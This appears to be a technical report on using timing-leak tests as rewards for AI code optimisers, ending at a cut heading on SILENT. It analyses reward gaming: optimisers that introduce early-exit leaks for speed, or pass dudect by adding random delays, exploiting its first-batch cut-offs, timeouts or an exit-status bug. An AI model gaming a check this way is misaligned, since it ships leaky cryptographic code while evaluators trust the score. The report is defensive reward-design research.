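# Turning timing-leak test results into a reward for automated code optimisation: gates, penalties and inconclusive results

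## Timing leaks, leak tests and rewards

A timing attack recovers a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key, by measuring how long a program takes to run. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of the defences, dates the subject to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the running time of modular exponentiation, the main operation in several public-key systems, reveals private keys. The attacker does not need access to the program's memory, and may only need to send requests to a server and time the replies.

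Engineers have begun using AI systems to speed up code, including cryptographic code. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for example, an evolutionary search system rewrites cryptographic routines until a fitness score stops improving, and a human programmer reviews the best result before merging it. In this report, the optimiser is the model or search procedure that proposes faster versions, a candidate is any version it proposes, and the reference code is the program it starts from.

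A score based only on speed and correct output does not reflect timing leaks. The natural fix is to add a leak test to the score, but the test's result has to be converted into a number the optimiser can use. That result may be a t-value, a pass, a proof or sometimes no verdict. Different conversions favour different code, and some favour code that still leaks.

### The early exit

A timing leak is a difference in running time that depends on a secret and that an observer could measure. Take a server that compares a 16-byte secret token with whatever a visitor submits. The obvious program goes through the two byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch:

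```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if secret[i] != guess[i]: return "different"
return "equal"
```

The safe version always goes to the end. It combines each pair of bytes with an exclusive-or, which gives zero only when the two agree, and collects the results:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (secret[i] XOR guess[i])
if diff == 0: return "equal", else return "different"
```

The first program runs slightly longer when the first byte of the guess is right, because the loop goes round once more. An attacker can therefore try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. With blind guessing, there would be 256¹⁶ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues,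 2025) uses a similar pair of assembly programs as its running example and points out that the attacker's work grows only linearly with the length of the secret. In an introduction to the subject for the company Taurus, Aumasson and Kaourintin cite a real case from 2009, in which a comparison of this kind in Google's Keyczar library exposed message authentication codes. A difference of a few processor cycles is sufficient if the attacker can take enough measurements, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025).

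The safe version is constant-time code: code whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. (A variable-time instruction is one whose duration depends on the numbers it works on; integer division is the usual example.) The name is a little misleading. Encrypting a large file takes longer than encrypting a small one, and this does no harm so long as the length is public. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, state the condition exactly. They log every memory address that a running program reads or writes and the outcome of every conditional branch, and call the log a leakage trace. A deterministic program with public input *p* and secret input *s* is constant-time if

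trace(*p*, *s*) = trace(*p*, *s′*) for every *p*, *s* and *s′*.

The early exit fails this condition because the length of its trace depends on the secret. However, the definition concerns the flow of data through the program, not measured time, and its coverage depends on what the log contains. Brumley observes that the traditional model ignores instructions with variable duration. The KyberSlash attack used such an instruction, a division in many implementations of the post-quantum encryption scheme Kyber.

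Both programs return the same answer on every input, so functional tests cannot tell them apart. A speed benchmark can, but the leaky program scores better on it. If the guesses are random, the first bytes differ in 255 cases out of 256, and the early-exit version runs its loop 1.004 times on average, against 16 for the safe version. Brumley quotes the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's warning that "Skipping an operation is faster than doing it". An optimiser judged only on speed and correctness can therefore introduce the leak by removing the extra work that hides the secret, since that work slows the program without changing its answers.

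Compilers provide measured evidence of this. Much like an AI optimiser with a functional test suite, a compiler tries to make a program faster and may make any change that preserves its output. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight hardened cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures and ran 44,604 experiments, comparing execution traces under different secret keys. In several of the libraries they found branches and memory accesses that depended on secrets, including in code whose source other researchers had formally verified as free of them. The compilers had recognised certain arithmetic patterns and replaced them with branches or table look-ups. Conoly and colleagues report that buffer comparison is repeatedly affected, because compilers detect what the careful version computes and substitute one that is faster on average but leaks. A language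 model can rewrite far more of a program than a compiler pass can, so it would probably find at least as many such shortcuts, though this is an inference from the compiler results.

### Statistical tests and formal verifiers

Programmers have two main ways to test for timing leaks. One is a statistical test that runs the compiled program many times on two classes of input, commonly one fixed secret and a stream of random ones, and checks whether the running times differ between the classes by more than chance would explain. The best-known tool, dudect, computes a t-value (the difference between the two mean times divided by its estimated standard error). Aumasson and Kaourintin tried it on a small implementation of the hash function SHA-3. The original code gave maximum t-values between 1.9 and 2.5. After they added a short secret-dependent branch, the value reached 10.69 within about 90,000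 measurements.

A formal verifier analyses the source or the binary without timing it. It tries to prove the trace equality described above for all secrets, including those that no test run would happen to draw. Its conclusions hold only within its model of the machine, so the code can still leak through an effect that the model omits. A statistical test can detect such a leak if it shows up in timings on the machine in use, but it covers only a sample of the secrets.

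| Check | Output | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | A t-value or similar statistic | How clearly the two classes differ in this sample |
| Statistical test | Leak found | The difference is larger than chance would readily produce |
| Statistical test | No leak found | These measurements, on this machine, showed no clear difference |
| Statistical test | No verdict | The data were too few or too noisy to decide |
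| Formal verifier | Proof | Within the model, no trace depends on the secret |
| Formal verifier | Counterexample | Two particular secrets produce different traces |
| Formal verifier | Unknown, or out of time | Nothing in either direction |

The favourable outputs in the table differ greatly in strength. A proof covers every input in the model. dudect's most favourable message is "For the moment, maybe constant time", and the tool keeps measuring until someone stops it. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Testing*, a guide for auditors of cryptographic code, warns that dudect cannot guarantee the absence of leaks. Some authors use more than one method for this reason. *FreeSBee* (2026), a compiler project that removes timing variation automatically, checks its output on AES encryption with both statistical measurements and static timing analysis of the binary.

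A false positive, or type-1 error, is a report of a leak that doesn't exist. For example, Timecop, a tool that marks secret memory and traces its use during a run, flags a program that branches harmlessly on a copy of the public key stored in the secret key. A false negative, or type-2 error, is a failure to report a leak that does exist, as when dudect has too few samples to detect a small timing difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a leak of a given size. A test with 90% power for a ten-cycle leak misses one such leak in ten, and its power for a two-cycle leak will be lower.

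### Rewards, gates and penalties

A reward is a number that scores a candidate. In search, the system keeps the candidates with the highest rewards and derives new ones from them, but the model that writes the code does not change. In reinforcement learning, training uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable.

Much current training of code models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. The model writes several candidates for the same task, and the algorithm scores each against its own group. In the notation of *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), candidate *i* with reward *rᵢ* receives the advantage

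*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The rest of the method limits how far one update can move the model and keeps it close to a reference copy.

Suppose an optimiser proposes four versions of the token comparison, all with correct output, and the reward is the speed-up over the reference code. Versions A, B and C are constant-time, and D exits early. The numbers in this example are invented.

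| Candidate | Speed-up | Advantage, speed only | Reward if a leak test stops D | Advantage, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 1.0 | −0.82 | 1.0 | +0.36 |
| B, safe | 1.1 | −0.57 | 1.1 | +0.57 |
| C, safe | 1.2 | −0.32 | 1.2 | +0.78 |
| D, leaks | 2.0 | +1.70 | 0 | −1.71 |

With speed alone as the reward, training moves the model towards D and away from C, which is a real and safe improvement of 20%. It moves away from C because each candidate is scored against the group's mean, so a single undetected leak distorts the score of every leak-free candidate in the group. When all the candidates in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group gives training no direction. This happens when a leak test is so strict that every candidate fails it.

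The fourth column of the table applies a gate, a rule that pays the speed reward only if the candidate passes the leak test. The main alternative is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward that grows with a leakage statistic. If *S* is the speed reward, *L* the statistic and λ a weight that the designer chooses, then

gate: *R* = *S* if the test is passed, and 0 otherwise;
penalty: *R* = *S* − λ*L*.

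A gate treats a barely detectable leak the same as a large one, and it forces a decision about inconclusive results. A penalty distinguishes between leaks by degree, but it can reward the optimiser for accepting leakage in exchange for speed. In the example, D still beats C unless λ*L* exceeds 0.8. How well either rule works also depends on how closely *L* or the pass verdict tracks the leak itself, which is a problem because of where the tests come from.

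These tests were designed to advise developers. A developer who runs dudect wants safe code and gains nothing from a mistaken pass. Trail of Bits advises developers to run the tool for longer when the result matters, to try several input distributions and compilers, and to trace any leak to its source. Both the tests and this advice assume a user who will question a pass. An optimiser is rewarded for any pass, even if the code is unsafe and passed only because of a weakness in the test.

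Testing many candidates can make a wrong result likely even when each test is fairly reliable. If a test has 90% power, a developer who checks one leaky program has a 10% chance of a false pass. If an optimiser submits twenty leaky candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and any that passes receives the full reward for its speed. False positives also accumulate. With a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight safe candidates will be wrongly flagged.

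Candidates can also farm the reward, which means getting a favourable test outcome without having the property that the test is meant to check. Aumasson and Kaourintin mention random delays as a way to weaken a timing signal, though the delays may not stop a realistic attack. Such delays widen the spread of the measurements and so tend to lower the t-value, but the code's timing still depends on the secret. With a verifier, code too complicated to analyse within the time limit may also raise the reward if timeouts are treated leniently. The optimiser doesn't need to intend any of this, because training or selection reinforces whatever scored well.

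Something similar has already happened with correctness tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that rewarding a model directly for shorter running time raised its score on a test of speed by 15% but lowered the share of problems it solved correctly at the first attempt by 2 to 4%. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* attributes the difficulty to weak tests, noisy timings and sparse rewards, which together can favour a fast but wrong program. A better test suite can expose wrong answers, but it can't expose an early exit that leaks information through timing, because the answers are still correct.

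### Published training runs

As of late 2026, no published training run appears to use a timing-leak test as all or part of its reward, though unpublished work inside companies may differ. Claims about how particular reward rules affect timing leaks therefore rest on argument, the known error rates of the tests, and experiments with similar rewards.

Work on making code faster leaves out timing leaks. The environments of Chambon and colleagues pass the reward a correctness gate, a gate for sufficient speed and a graded speed score. *Afterburner* (2025), which also trains with GRPO, rewards relative gains in time and memory and keeps that part of the reward between −1 and 1. Leaving out leaks is reasonable for competition problems, where programs handle no secrets. It is less reasonable in *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), where a language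 model designs hardware accelerators for cryptographic functions. The study treats constant-time behaviour as a design intent and leaves verification and leakage analysis to future work.

Some existing rewards for code security use tests other than timing-leak tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) averages a signal from automated vulnerability detection with one from unit tests. Unlike a gate, an average lets a good score on one signal make up for a poor score on the other, and it is not a deduction for leakage either. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a functional score and a security score. In its small pilot, the trained model's programs were 100% clean under a static analyser, yet only 60% were syntactically valid and only 5% passed at least one test. A clean report means little if the program does not work, and a security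 score that every candidate earns in full cannot guide training towards safer code.

The closest work to combining a leak detector with an AI optimiser is on repairing leaky code. *ZeroLeak* (2023) uses a language model to write constant-time patches and checks them by examining execution paths and memory accesses. The patches are meant only to remove leaks, and the check results are not used to train the model. In circuit design, *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) reports that researchers have used reinforcement learning to combine countermeasures against side-channel attacks, the wider class that includes timing attacks. That work also aims for resistance to attack, so the learner has no reward for speed to balance against security.

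## dudect: using a t-value as the reward

Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, of KU Leuven, released dudect as a few hundred lines of C and described it in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017). The tool needs no model of the processor because it measures on the machine where the code will run. It is an obvious first choice for a leakage measure in a reward because it works on any candidate that compiles, and its t-value rises as the evidence of a leak gets stronger. However, an optimiser can also lower the t-value without removing the leak, and some ways of doing so are easier than removing it.

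### From running times to a verdict

The tester supplies the function to time and a routine that prepares the fixed and random inputs. The *Dudect* chapter of Trail of Bits' testing handbook provides templates for both.

dudect's result depends heavily on which input the tester fixes. For example, the early-exit comparison of a 16-byte token might take 5 cycles for each pass through the loop. If the fixed guess equals the secret, the loop runs 16 times for the fixed class and 1.004 times on average for the random class, a gap of about 75 cycles. If the first byte of the fixed guess is wrong, the loop runs once for the fixed class and the gap is only 0.02 cycles. The program leaks just as much in both cases, but with a standard deviation of 200 cycles, dudect would need about 20 billion measurements per class to report the leak in the second case and fewer than its minimum of 10,000 in the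 first.

According to the documentation of *dudect-bencher*, a Rust version of dudect, testers need an idea of where the leak might be before they choose the input classes. A developer who has just written the code usually has such an idea. In a training run, however, the tester chooses the classes before the optimiser writes the candidate, and a rewrite may move the leak to inputs outside both classes. In the original tool's README, Reparaz and colleagues invite readers to send in code that leaks but still passes, so that they can improve the test. An optimiser with dudect in its reward searches for the same kind of code, but nobody improves the test each time it finds some.

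dudect chooses the class of each input with a random bit and prepares the whole batch before it starts timing. The classes therefore alternate in random order. This matters because processors drift: a chip that warms up and lowers its clock speed would otherwise slow whichever class came second, and the test would report a leak that does not exist.

Some calls take far longer than the rest, often because the operating system interrupted the program. These slow calls inflate the standard deviation and hide small differences. dudect counters them by cropping, which means repeating the comparison without the slowest measurements. *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels* (Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. dudect uses its first batch of measurements to set 100 cut-off times. The lowest admits the fastest 6.7% of calls, and the highest admits the fastest 99.9%.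 Each cut-off has its own data set, and dudect adds each later measurement to every set whose cut-off it falls below. It then runs 102 t-tests: one on each of the 100 data sets, one on all the measurements, and one on their variance.

Each is a Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows the two classes to differ in size and in spread:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the mean running times of the two classes, *s*₁ and *s*₂ their standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of measurements. The numerator estimates the leak in cycles, and the denominator is the standard error of that estimate. dudect reports the largest absolute t-value from the 102 tests, and declares a leak when a test with at least 10,000 measurements has an absolute t-value above ten.

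The README describes any t-value above 5 as very likely a timing leak, but the tool's verdicts use a higher threshold. In the README's sample run on a deliberately leaky elliptic-curve routine, a t-value of 8.22 produces the message "For the moment, maybe constant time", which changes to "Probably not constant time" at 11.35. For a comparison built on the standard C function memcmp, which may stop at the first mismatch, the t-value reaches 1,271 after 370,000 measurements, and the verdict is "Definitely not constant time".

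### How t depends on the number of measurements

If both classes have *n* measurements and the same standard deviation σ, and the true difference between their means is δ, the formula reduces to

*t* ≈ (δ/σ) × √(*n*/2).

A leak of 20 cycles with a standard deviation of 200 and 10,000 measurements per class gives a *t* of 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7.1. Quadrupling the number of measurements doubles *t* to 14.1. With enough measurements, any real difference in means, however small, will push *t* past any fixed threshold. For code that does not leak, δ is zero and *t* keeps fluctuating around zero. In the README's sample run on a constant-time comparison, the reported maximum stays between 1.19 and 2.78 over about 70 million measurements.

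This growth is what a developer wants from a detector, since patience buys sensitivity. It makes *t* a poor measure of how bad a leak is. A 2-cycle leak measured a million times per class also yields 7.1, the same as a leak ten times larger measured 10,000 times. Solving for *n* gives the cost of a detection:

*n* = 2 × (*t*σ/δ)².

For the 20-cycle leak, the expected *t* is 4.5 after 4,050 measurements per class and 10 after 20,000. At 10,000 per class, dudect's own cut-off of 10 would therefore miss the leak almost every time, while a cut-off of 4.5 would nearly always catch it.

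### The 4.5 threshold

The t-value threshold of 4.5 comes from hardware testing. Reparaz writes on his website that dudect borrows leakage detection tests that chip evaluators had long used, and he uses 4.5 as the threshold in his own demonstration. In it, a table-based AES implementation reaches a t-value above 100 within about a million measurements, while a constant-time implementation stays below 4.5 for several million.

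The number comes from Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) proposed for certifying cryptographic devices. The tester records a device's power consumption during each encryption, divides the recordings into two sets, and computes Welch's *t* at each instant. The device fails if *t* goes above 4.5 or below −4.5. With large samples and no leak, *t* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the probability of a value outside ±4.5 is about 7 in a million.

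One recording contains thousands of instants, so that small probability adds up. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, calculated that *t* for a leak-free device exceeds 4.5 at some instant with probability 0.00068 over 100 instants, 0.066 over 10,000, and 0.9987 over a million. Goodwill and colleagues had guarded against these false alarms by splitting the data into two independent experiments. A device fails only if *t* passes the threshold in both, at the same instant and in the same direction. For a leak-free device, this would happen at a given instant about twice in 100 billion trials.

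dudect omits the second experiment, and one crossing is sufficient. Its 102 tests use overlapping data, so under the normal approximation the chance that at least one of them exceeds 4.5 on a single look at leak-free code is at most 0.0007. But dudect looks again after every batch, and running times often have long tails that a normal curve does not describe well. A cut-off of ten leaves a wide margin for both problems, at the price of roughly five times as many measurements as 4.5 would need for the same leak. Someone who takes the tool's statistic and attaches the hardware threshold to it, because 4.5 is the familiar number, gives up this margin.

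Unlike dudect, TVLA ties the amount of data to what an attacker could collect. Goodwill and colleagues set the main sample at twice as many encryptions as an attacker could reasonably collect, and if the device restricts the number of recordings per key, the tester observes the same restriction. For a moderate security level, they ask for at least 5,000 operations and three hours of collection. A pass therefore relates to an attacker who can collect a definite amount of data. In their trial, two unprotected AES devices failed with maximum t-values of 74.9 and 190, the first after only four minutes of collection. A third device, protected by masking (mixing random values into the computation), never exceeded 3.94 and passed.

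Even on the first device, which leaked heavily, one family of 128 tests produced t-values at or below 4.17. Those tests divided the recordings by a value that barely affected power consumption. Goodwill and colleagues therefore divide the recordings in many ways and fail a device if any one division shows a leak. They also search for a fixed input that forces zeros in particular places in the middle of the cipher. Most uses of dudect, by contrast, compare only one pair of classes.

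Experts in hardware evaluation have warned against reading too much into the *t*-value. In *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, Standaert (2017) objects that some evaluators treat TVLA as a pass-fail test of whether an implementation is safe, without defining "safe". He argues that the test has limited quantitative meaning on its own. A penalty proportional to *t* relies on the statistic even more than those evaluators do, because it treats every reduction in *t* as an improvement.

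### What counts as a pass

dudect stops by itself only when it finds a difference, so it has no result that corresponds to a pass. An automated reward therefore needs a limit on how long dudect runs, and reaching that limit shows only that dudect has not yet detected a difference.

The handbook chapter's sample script for automated testing treats a timeout as a pass. It stops dudect after five minutes, which produces the timeout code 124. The script then prints that it detected no timing vulnerability and marks the test as successful. A project that runs the script regularly gets many five-minute chances to find a leak in the same code, while an optimiser may need only one lucky pass per candidate.

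The script has a second problem when used with the C template on the same page. The template's main function calls the test but does not return its result, so the program exits with status 0 even when dudect has found a leak. The script also treats status 0 as success. Used exactly as printed, the script and template approve code that leaks and code that runs out of time, and reject little except a crash. A person would notice the words "Probably not constant time" in the log, but a reward function that reads only the exit status would give every leaky candidate the full reward, and the training curves would look excellent despite the leaks.

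### Lowering t with random delays

An optimiser can change three quantities in the formula for *t*: the difference δ, the spread σ and the sample size *n*. Only a smaller δ makes the code safer in the intended sense, but the optimiser can also raise σ by adding one line that waits for a random time.

Suppose a candidate has the 20-cycle leak from before, and the optimiser adds a delay with a standard deviation of 400 cycles that does not depend on the input. Independent variances add, so the new standard deviation is √(200² + 400²), or 447 cycles, and *t* falls from 7.1 to 3.2. If a tester takes a fixed 10,000 measurements per class and applies one uncropped test with a threshold of 4.5, the chance that the candidate passes rises from about 0.5% to 91%. The 20-cycle difference is still there, but an attacker whose measurements are as noisy as the tester's needs five times as many to detect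 it, because the variance has grown fivefold.

A factor of five is some protection, and it could matter on a device that locks after a few thousand attempts. But the protection depends on how noisy the attacker's own measurements are. If the attacker times the program over a network, where the standard deviation is already 10,000 cycles, the delay raises the variance by 0.16%, so the attacker needs 0.16% more measurements. The same delay more than halves the t-value on the quiet test machine.

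Delays slow the code, so a speed reward should discourage them, but the size of the slowdown depends on how the delays are distributed. A delay spread evenly between zero and 1,386 cycles has the required standard deviation and adds about 690 cycles per call on average. An optimiser can reach the same standard deviation by waiting about 12,700 cycles on one call in a thousand, which adds an average of 13 cycles per call. On a function that takes 1,000 cycles, the even delay makes the code 69% slower and the rare one makes it 1.3% slower.

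Cropping removes most of the benefit of the rare delay. The delayed calls are the slowest by a wide margin, so a data set of the fastest 99% of calls contains none of them. The table compares the three versions, assuming normally distributed original timings and 10,000 measurements per class before cropping.

| | No delay | Even delay, 0 to 1,386 cycles | 12,700 cycles on one call in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
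| Leak (cycles) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average cost of the delay (cycles) | 0 | 693 | 13 |
| Standard deviation (cycles) | 200 | 447 | 447 |
| Expected *t*, all measurements | 7.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected *t*, fastest 99% | 6.8 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Expected *t*, fastest half | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Because dudect reports the largest value over all its tests, the rare delay gains the optimiser almost nothing, which is an advantage over a single t-test on raw timings. The even delay still works, because it affects fast and slow calls alike and no cut-off separates it from the ordinary running time. Cropping slightly weakens the test here, since it discards data without removing the noise. A candidate whose leaky shortcut saves 1,000 cycles can add the 690-cycle even delay and still be faster than the safe version. A smaller delay may also be enough. An average of 420 cycles lowers the expected *t* to 4.5,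 where the candidate passes about half the time, and an optimiser that submits many candidates can accept that pass rate.

Cropping also doesn't help detect leaks in the slowest calls. A branch that adds 2,000 cycles to one call in a hundred, in only one of the two classes, produces the same average difference of 20 cycles, but most of the cropped data sets exclude those calls. The uncropped test gives a t-value of about 5.8, and the test on the variance gives just under ten, which is presumably why the tool includes it. At 10,000 measurements per class, neither would usually trigger a detection.

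dudect also leaves a gap by fixing its cut-offs from the first batch. A candidate that keeps state between calls and runs slowly at first would set them too high. Every later measurement would then fall below every cut-off, the 100 cropped tests would become copies of the uncropped one, and the rare delay would work again. Nobody appears to have reported an optimiser that found this gap. A cache that fills during the first few thousand calls has a similar effect, so the code would not have to look like an attack on the test.

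Noise can also come from outside the candidate. Trail of Bits warn that unrelated work inside the timed function, such as key generation, may mask a leak, and that a leak may not show up on a machine running many concurrent processes. They recommend tying the test to one processor core and keeping other work off it. A training cluster that evaluates hundreds of candidates at once tends to create the opposite conditions. Leaky candidates would get lower t-values there, so a threshold or penalty weight chosen on a quiet machine would be too lenient.

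### Fixed budgets and the normalised value

The dependence on *n* is the easiest of these problems to fix: give every candidate the same number of measurements, and differences in *t* no longer reflect how long each was tested. The test suite of *sigma-proofs*, a Rust library for zero-knowledge proofs, takes a fixed number of samples and fails the code only if the largest t-value exceeds 20. According to a comment in the source, this is insufficient to detect smaller differences. The compromise is sensible for a library's test suite, where it helps avoid false alarms each time somebody changes the code, but a reward with the same threshold would not penalise leaks with t-values of 20 or below.

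The budget has to be a number of measurements, not seconds. Under a time limit, if the timed function accounts for most of the run, a candidate that takes twice as long per call yields about half as many measurements, which lowers its t-value by about 29%. A faster candidate with the same leak yields more measurements and gets a higher *t*, so it is penalised partly for its speed, which the rest of the reward is meant to increase.

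dudect also prints a normalised value, which it labels tau. The *dudect-bencher* documentation defines it as

τ = *t* / √*N*,

where *N* is the number of measurements behind that t-value, both classes together. With two classes of equal size, τ settles near δ/(2σ), whatever the length of the run. The expression (5/τ)² then estimates how many measurements a tester would need for a t-value of 5. In the documentation's example, which compares two arrays with an early exit, about 46,000 measurements give a maximum *t* of 61.6 and a τ of 0.289, so that 300 measurements would have been enough.

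Normalising therefore lets a tester compare runs of different lengths, and it roughly indicates an attacker's effort under the conditions of the test. It doesn't correct for noise, because σ remains in the denominator. For the 20-cycle leak, τ is 0.05 without a delay and 0.022 with either of the random delays, if the tester uses all the measurements. The estimated number of measurements needed to reach a t-value of 5 rises from 10,000 to 50,000. A penalty proportional to τ would shrink by more than half even though the leak has not changed, just as a penalty on *t* does.

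A penalty on either value also penalises leak-free code for measurement noise. In the README's run on constant-time code, the maximum *t* varied by 1.6 although the program did not change. With a penalty weight of 0.1 per unit of *t*, that variation can change the reward by 0.16, which is more than a 10% speed-up adds when the reward is the speed-up itself. Under GRPO, training would then sometimes favour the slower of two safe programs because its t-value happened to be lower. Ignoring values below some floor would remove most of this noise, but it would also remove the penalty on any leak small enough to stay under the floor.

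An independent delay doesn't change the expected numerator of *t*, the difference between the two means, which stays at 20 cycles whatever the delay's distribution. The delay only makes the estimate less certain, raising the standard error from 2.8 cycles to 6.3 with 10,000 measurements per class. A reward based on this difference would therefore not consistently favour adding noise. The tester would still have to decide how many cycles to tolerate, and how to score a candidate when the uncertainty is wider than that tolerance.

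## RTLF and SILENT: error rates and the size of leak that counts

In their 2024 paper examining dudect's decision rule, Dunsche and colleagues also introduced a replacement, RTLF (R-Time-Leak-Finder). A year later, much of the same group at Ruhr University Bochum released a second tool, SILENT. RTLF lets the tester choose a false-positive rate, and SILENT also lets the tester choose how large a timing difference must be before it counts. Both tools look for evidence of a leak, but a reward needs evidence that a candidate does not leak. A tester can get this by reversing SILENT's test, so that it looks for evidence that the timing difference is smaller than the chosen size.

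### RTLF: a cut-off taken from the data

RTLF compares deciles instead of means. The first decile is the running time below which the fastest 10% of calls fall, the second is the time below which the fastest 20% fall, and so on up to the ninth. Two classes with the same mean can have different deciles, and a few very slow calls can change a mean a lot while barely changing a decile.

Even two sets of measurements of the same code have slightly different deciles, so RTLF first estimates how much difference noise alone produces. It uses a bootstrap, which imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples at random from the data already collected. For each class, RTLF draws two samples from that class's measurements 10,000 times and records how far apart their deciles are each time. Since both samples come from the same class, any gap is noise. For an accepted false-positive rate (α) of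 9%, RTLF discards the largest 1% of the gaps at each decile and takes the next largest as the cut-off, using the noisier of the two classes. It reports a leak if the classes differ by more than the cut-off at any decile. Each of the nine deciles has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the total chance is at most 9%. Dividing the permitted error rate among several tests is called the Bonferroni correction.

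To compare tools, Dunsche and colleagues built a server whose running time they could adjust with instructions that do nothing. They ran each tool 1,000 times per case. One tool was Mona, an older program that looks for a range of percentiles, at least 1% wide, in which the two classes do not overlap. The table shows the share of runs in which each tool reported a leak, with α set to 9% for RTLF and the plain t-test.

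| Case | Measurements per class | RTLF | dudect | Mona | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference (false alarms) | 15,000 | 9.2% | 0% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| No difference (false alarms) | 500,000 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Same mean, different spread | 30,000 | 59.1% | 0% | 68.3% | 40.9% |
| One class 1% slower | 30,000 | 22.6% | 0.2% | 25.6% | 43.8% |
| One class 1% slower | 500,000 | 97.5% | 50.9% | 33.2% | 31.6% |

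dudect raised no false alarms, but at 30,000 measurements it missed the 1% slowdown 998 times in 1,000. The t-test appears to do best in that row, but with the same number of measurements it also reported a leak in 30.6% of runs on identical classes, so many of its detections were probably luck. RTLF kept close to its chosen error rate and found nearly every leak with 500,000 measurements. At 30,000 it still missed the 1% slowdown in 77% of runs. RTLF controls how often safe code fails, and the chance that leaky code passes depends on how much data the tester collects.

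The comparison on the artificial server left out tlsfuzzer, a framework for testing implementations of the TLS encryption protocol, because its full set of tests needs at least three classes. On measurements from real TLS libraries, tlsfuzzer did better than dudect and Mona, but RTLF found the known leaks more consistently, especially with 30,000 measurements. RTLF found eight potential vulnerabilities in the newest versions of eleven libraries, and the team traced seven of them to specific places in the code. Error rates apply only to the inputs tested, and RTLF missed a known vulnerability in OpenSSL because none of the test inputs contained the long run of leading zeros that triggers it.

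### Dependent measurements

RTLF also reported a leak in the mbedTLS library, but the team could find no cause in the code. When they measured again, RTLF reported no leak, so they attributed the first result to the error rate they had allowed. This is plausible because they made up to 17 comparisons for each of 12 library versions at an error rate of 0.9%, and so could expect up to about two false alarms.

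*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the mbedTLS data and offered a different explanation. RTLF's guarantee assumes that the measurements are independent, but these were strongly correlated. SILENT, which allows for correlation, found no leak in the same data. It also estimated that reliably detecting a difference of the reported size would take about 13.4 million measurements, far more than the 500,000 per class in the original study. The two explanations are compatible, because correlation raises the false-alarm rate above the chosen one.

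Running times are rarely independent, because each call changes the state of the machine for the next one, for example by filling caches and training the branch predictor. Dunsche and colleagues measured the effect with a program that reads 512 kilobytes from a 32-megabyte block of memory. Their estimate of how many successive measurements influence one another averaged 29 when the program always read the same part of the block, and 132 when it read a random part each time.

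The usual standard error does not account for this. Suppose each class is a separate series in which neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The true variance of the mean is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times the value given by the formula for independent data. For leak-free code, the probability of a t-value outside ±4.5 rises from 7 in a million to 0.9%. With a correlation of 0.9, the true variance is 19 times the formula's value and the probability is about 30%. A reward based on such a test would penalise safe candidates because of how they use the cache.

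Measuring the classes in random order helps, but it doesn't always prevent false alarms. Kario (2023), in *Out of the Box Testing*, timed a simple server over a network connection within one machine, with inputs in random order and a test that should have raised one false alarm in 10,000 runs. At 200,000 measurements, the test reported a difference between identical inputs in about eight runs out of ten. This happened because the program that sent the inputs ran slightly different code for each class, which changed the timing of its requests and so the state of the server. The false alarms stopped when Kario generated all the inputs beforehand, saved them to a file in random order, and used the same code to send them all.

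Kario also recommends "canary" classes, duplicates of an existing class under another name. If the test finds a difference between duplicates more often than α allows, something is wrong with the measurement. This check would need to run throughout training, because candidates that happen to cancel a bias in the harness would get a higher reward than equally safe ones that do not.

Another defence is to compare measurements in pairs. In the sign test, the tester pairs each measurement from one class with a neighbouring one from the other and counts how often the first is slower. Without a leak, this should happen about half the time. A change in clock speed that lasts for thousands of calls affects both members of nearly every pair, so it barely changes the count. tlsfuzzer's documentation page *Timing analysis* describes this test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also considers how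 large the differences are. By default, the tool reports a leak only for p-values below 0.00001 (the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no leak), with a Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons. It also runs a Friedman test, which compares all the classes at once. The RTLF paper includes a t-test among those that decide tlsfuzzer's verdict, but the documentation says that the t-test is not used for the verdict because it is too sensitive to outliers.

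### SILENT: a difference the tester will tolerate

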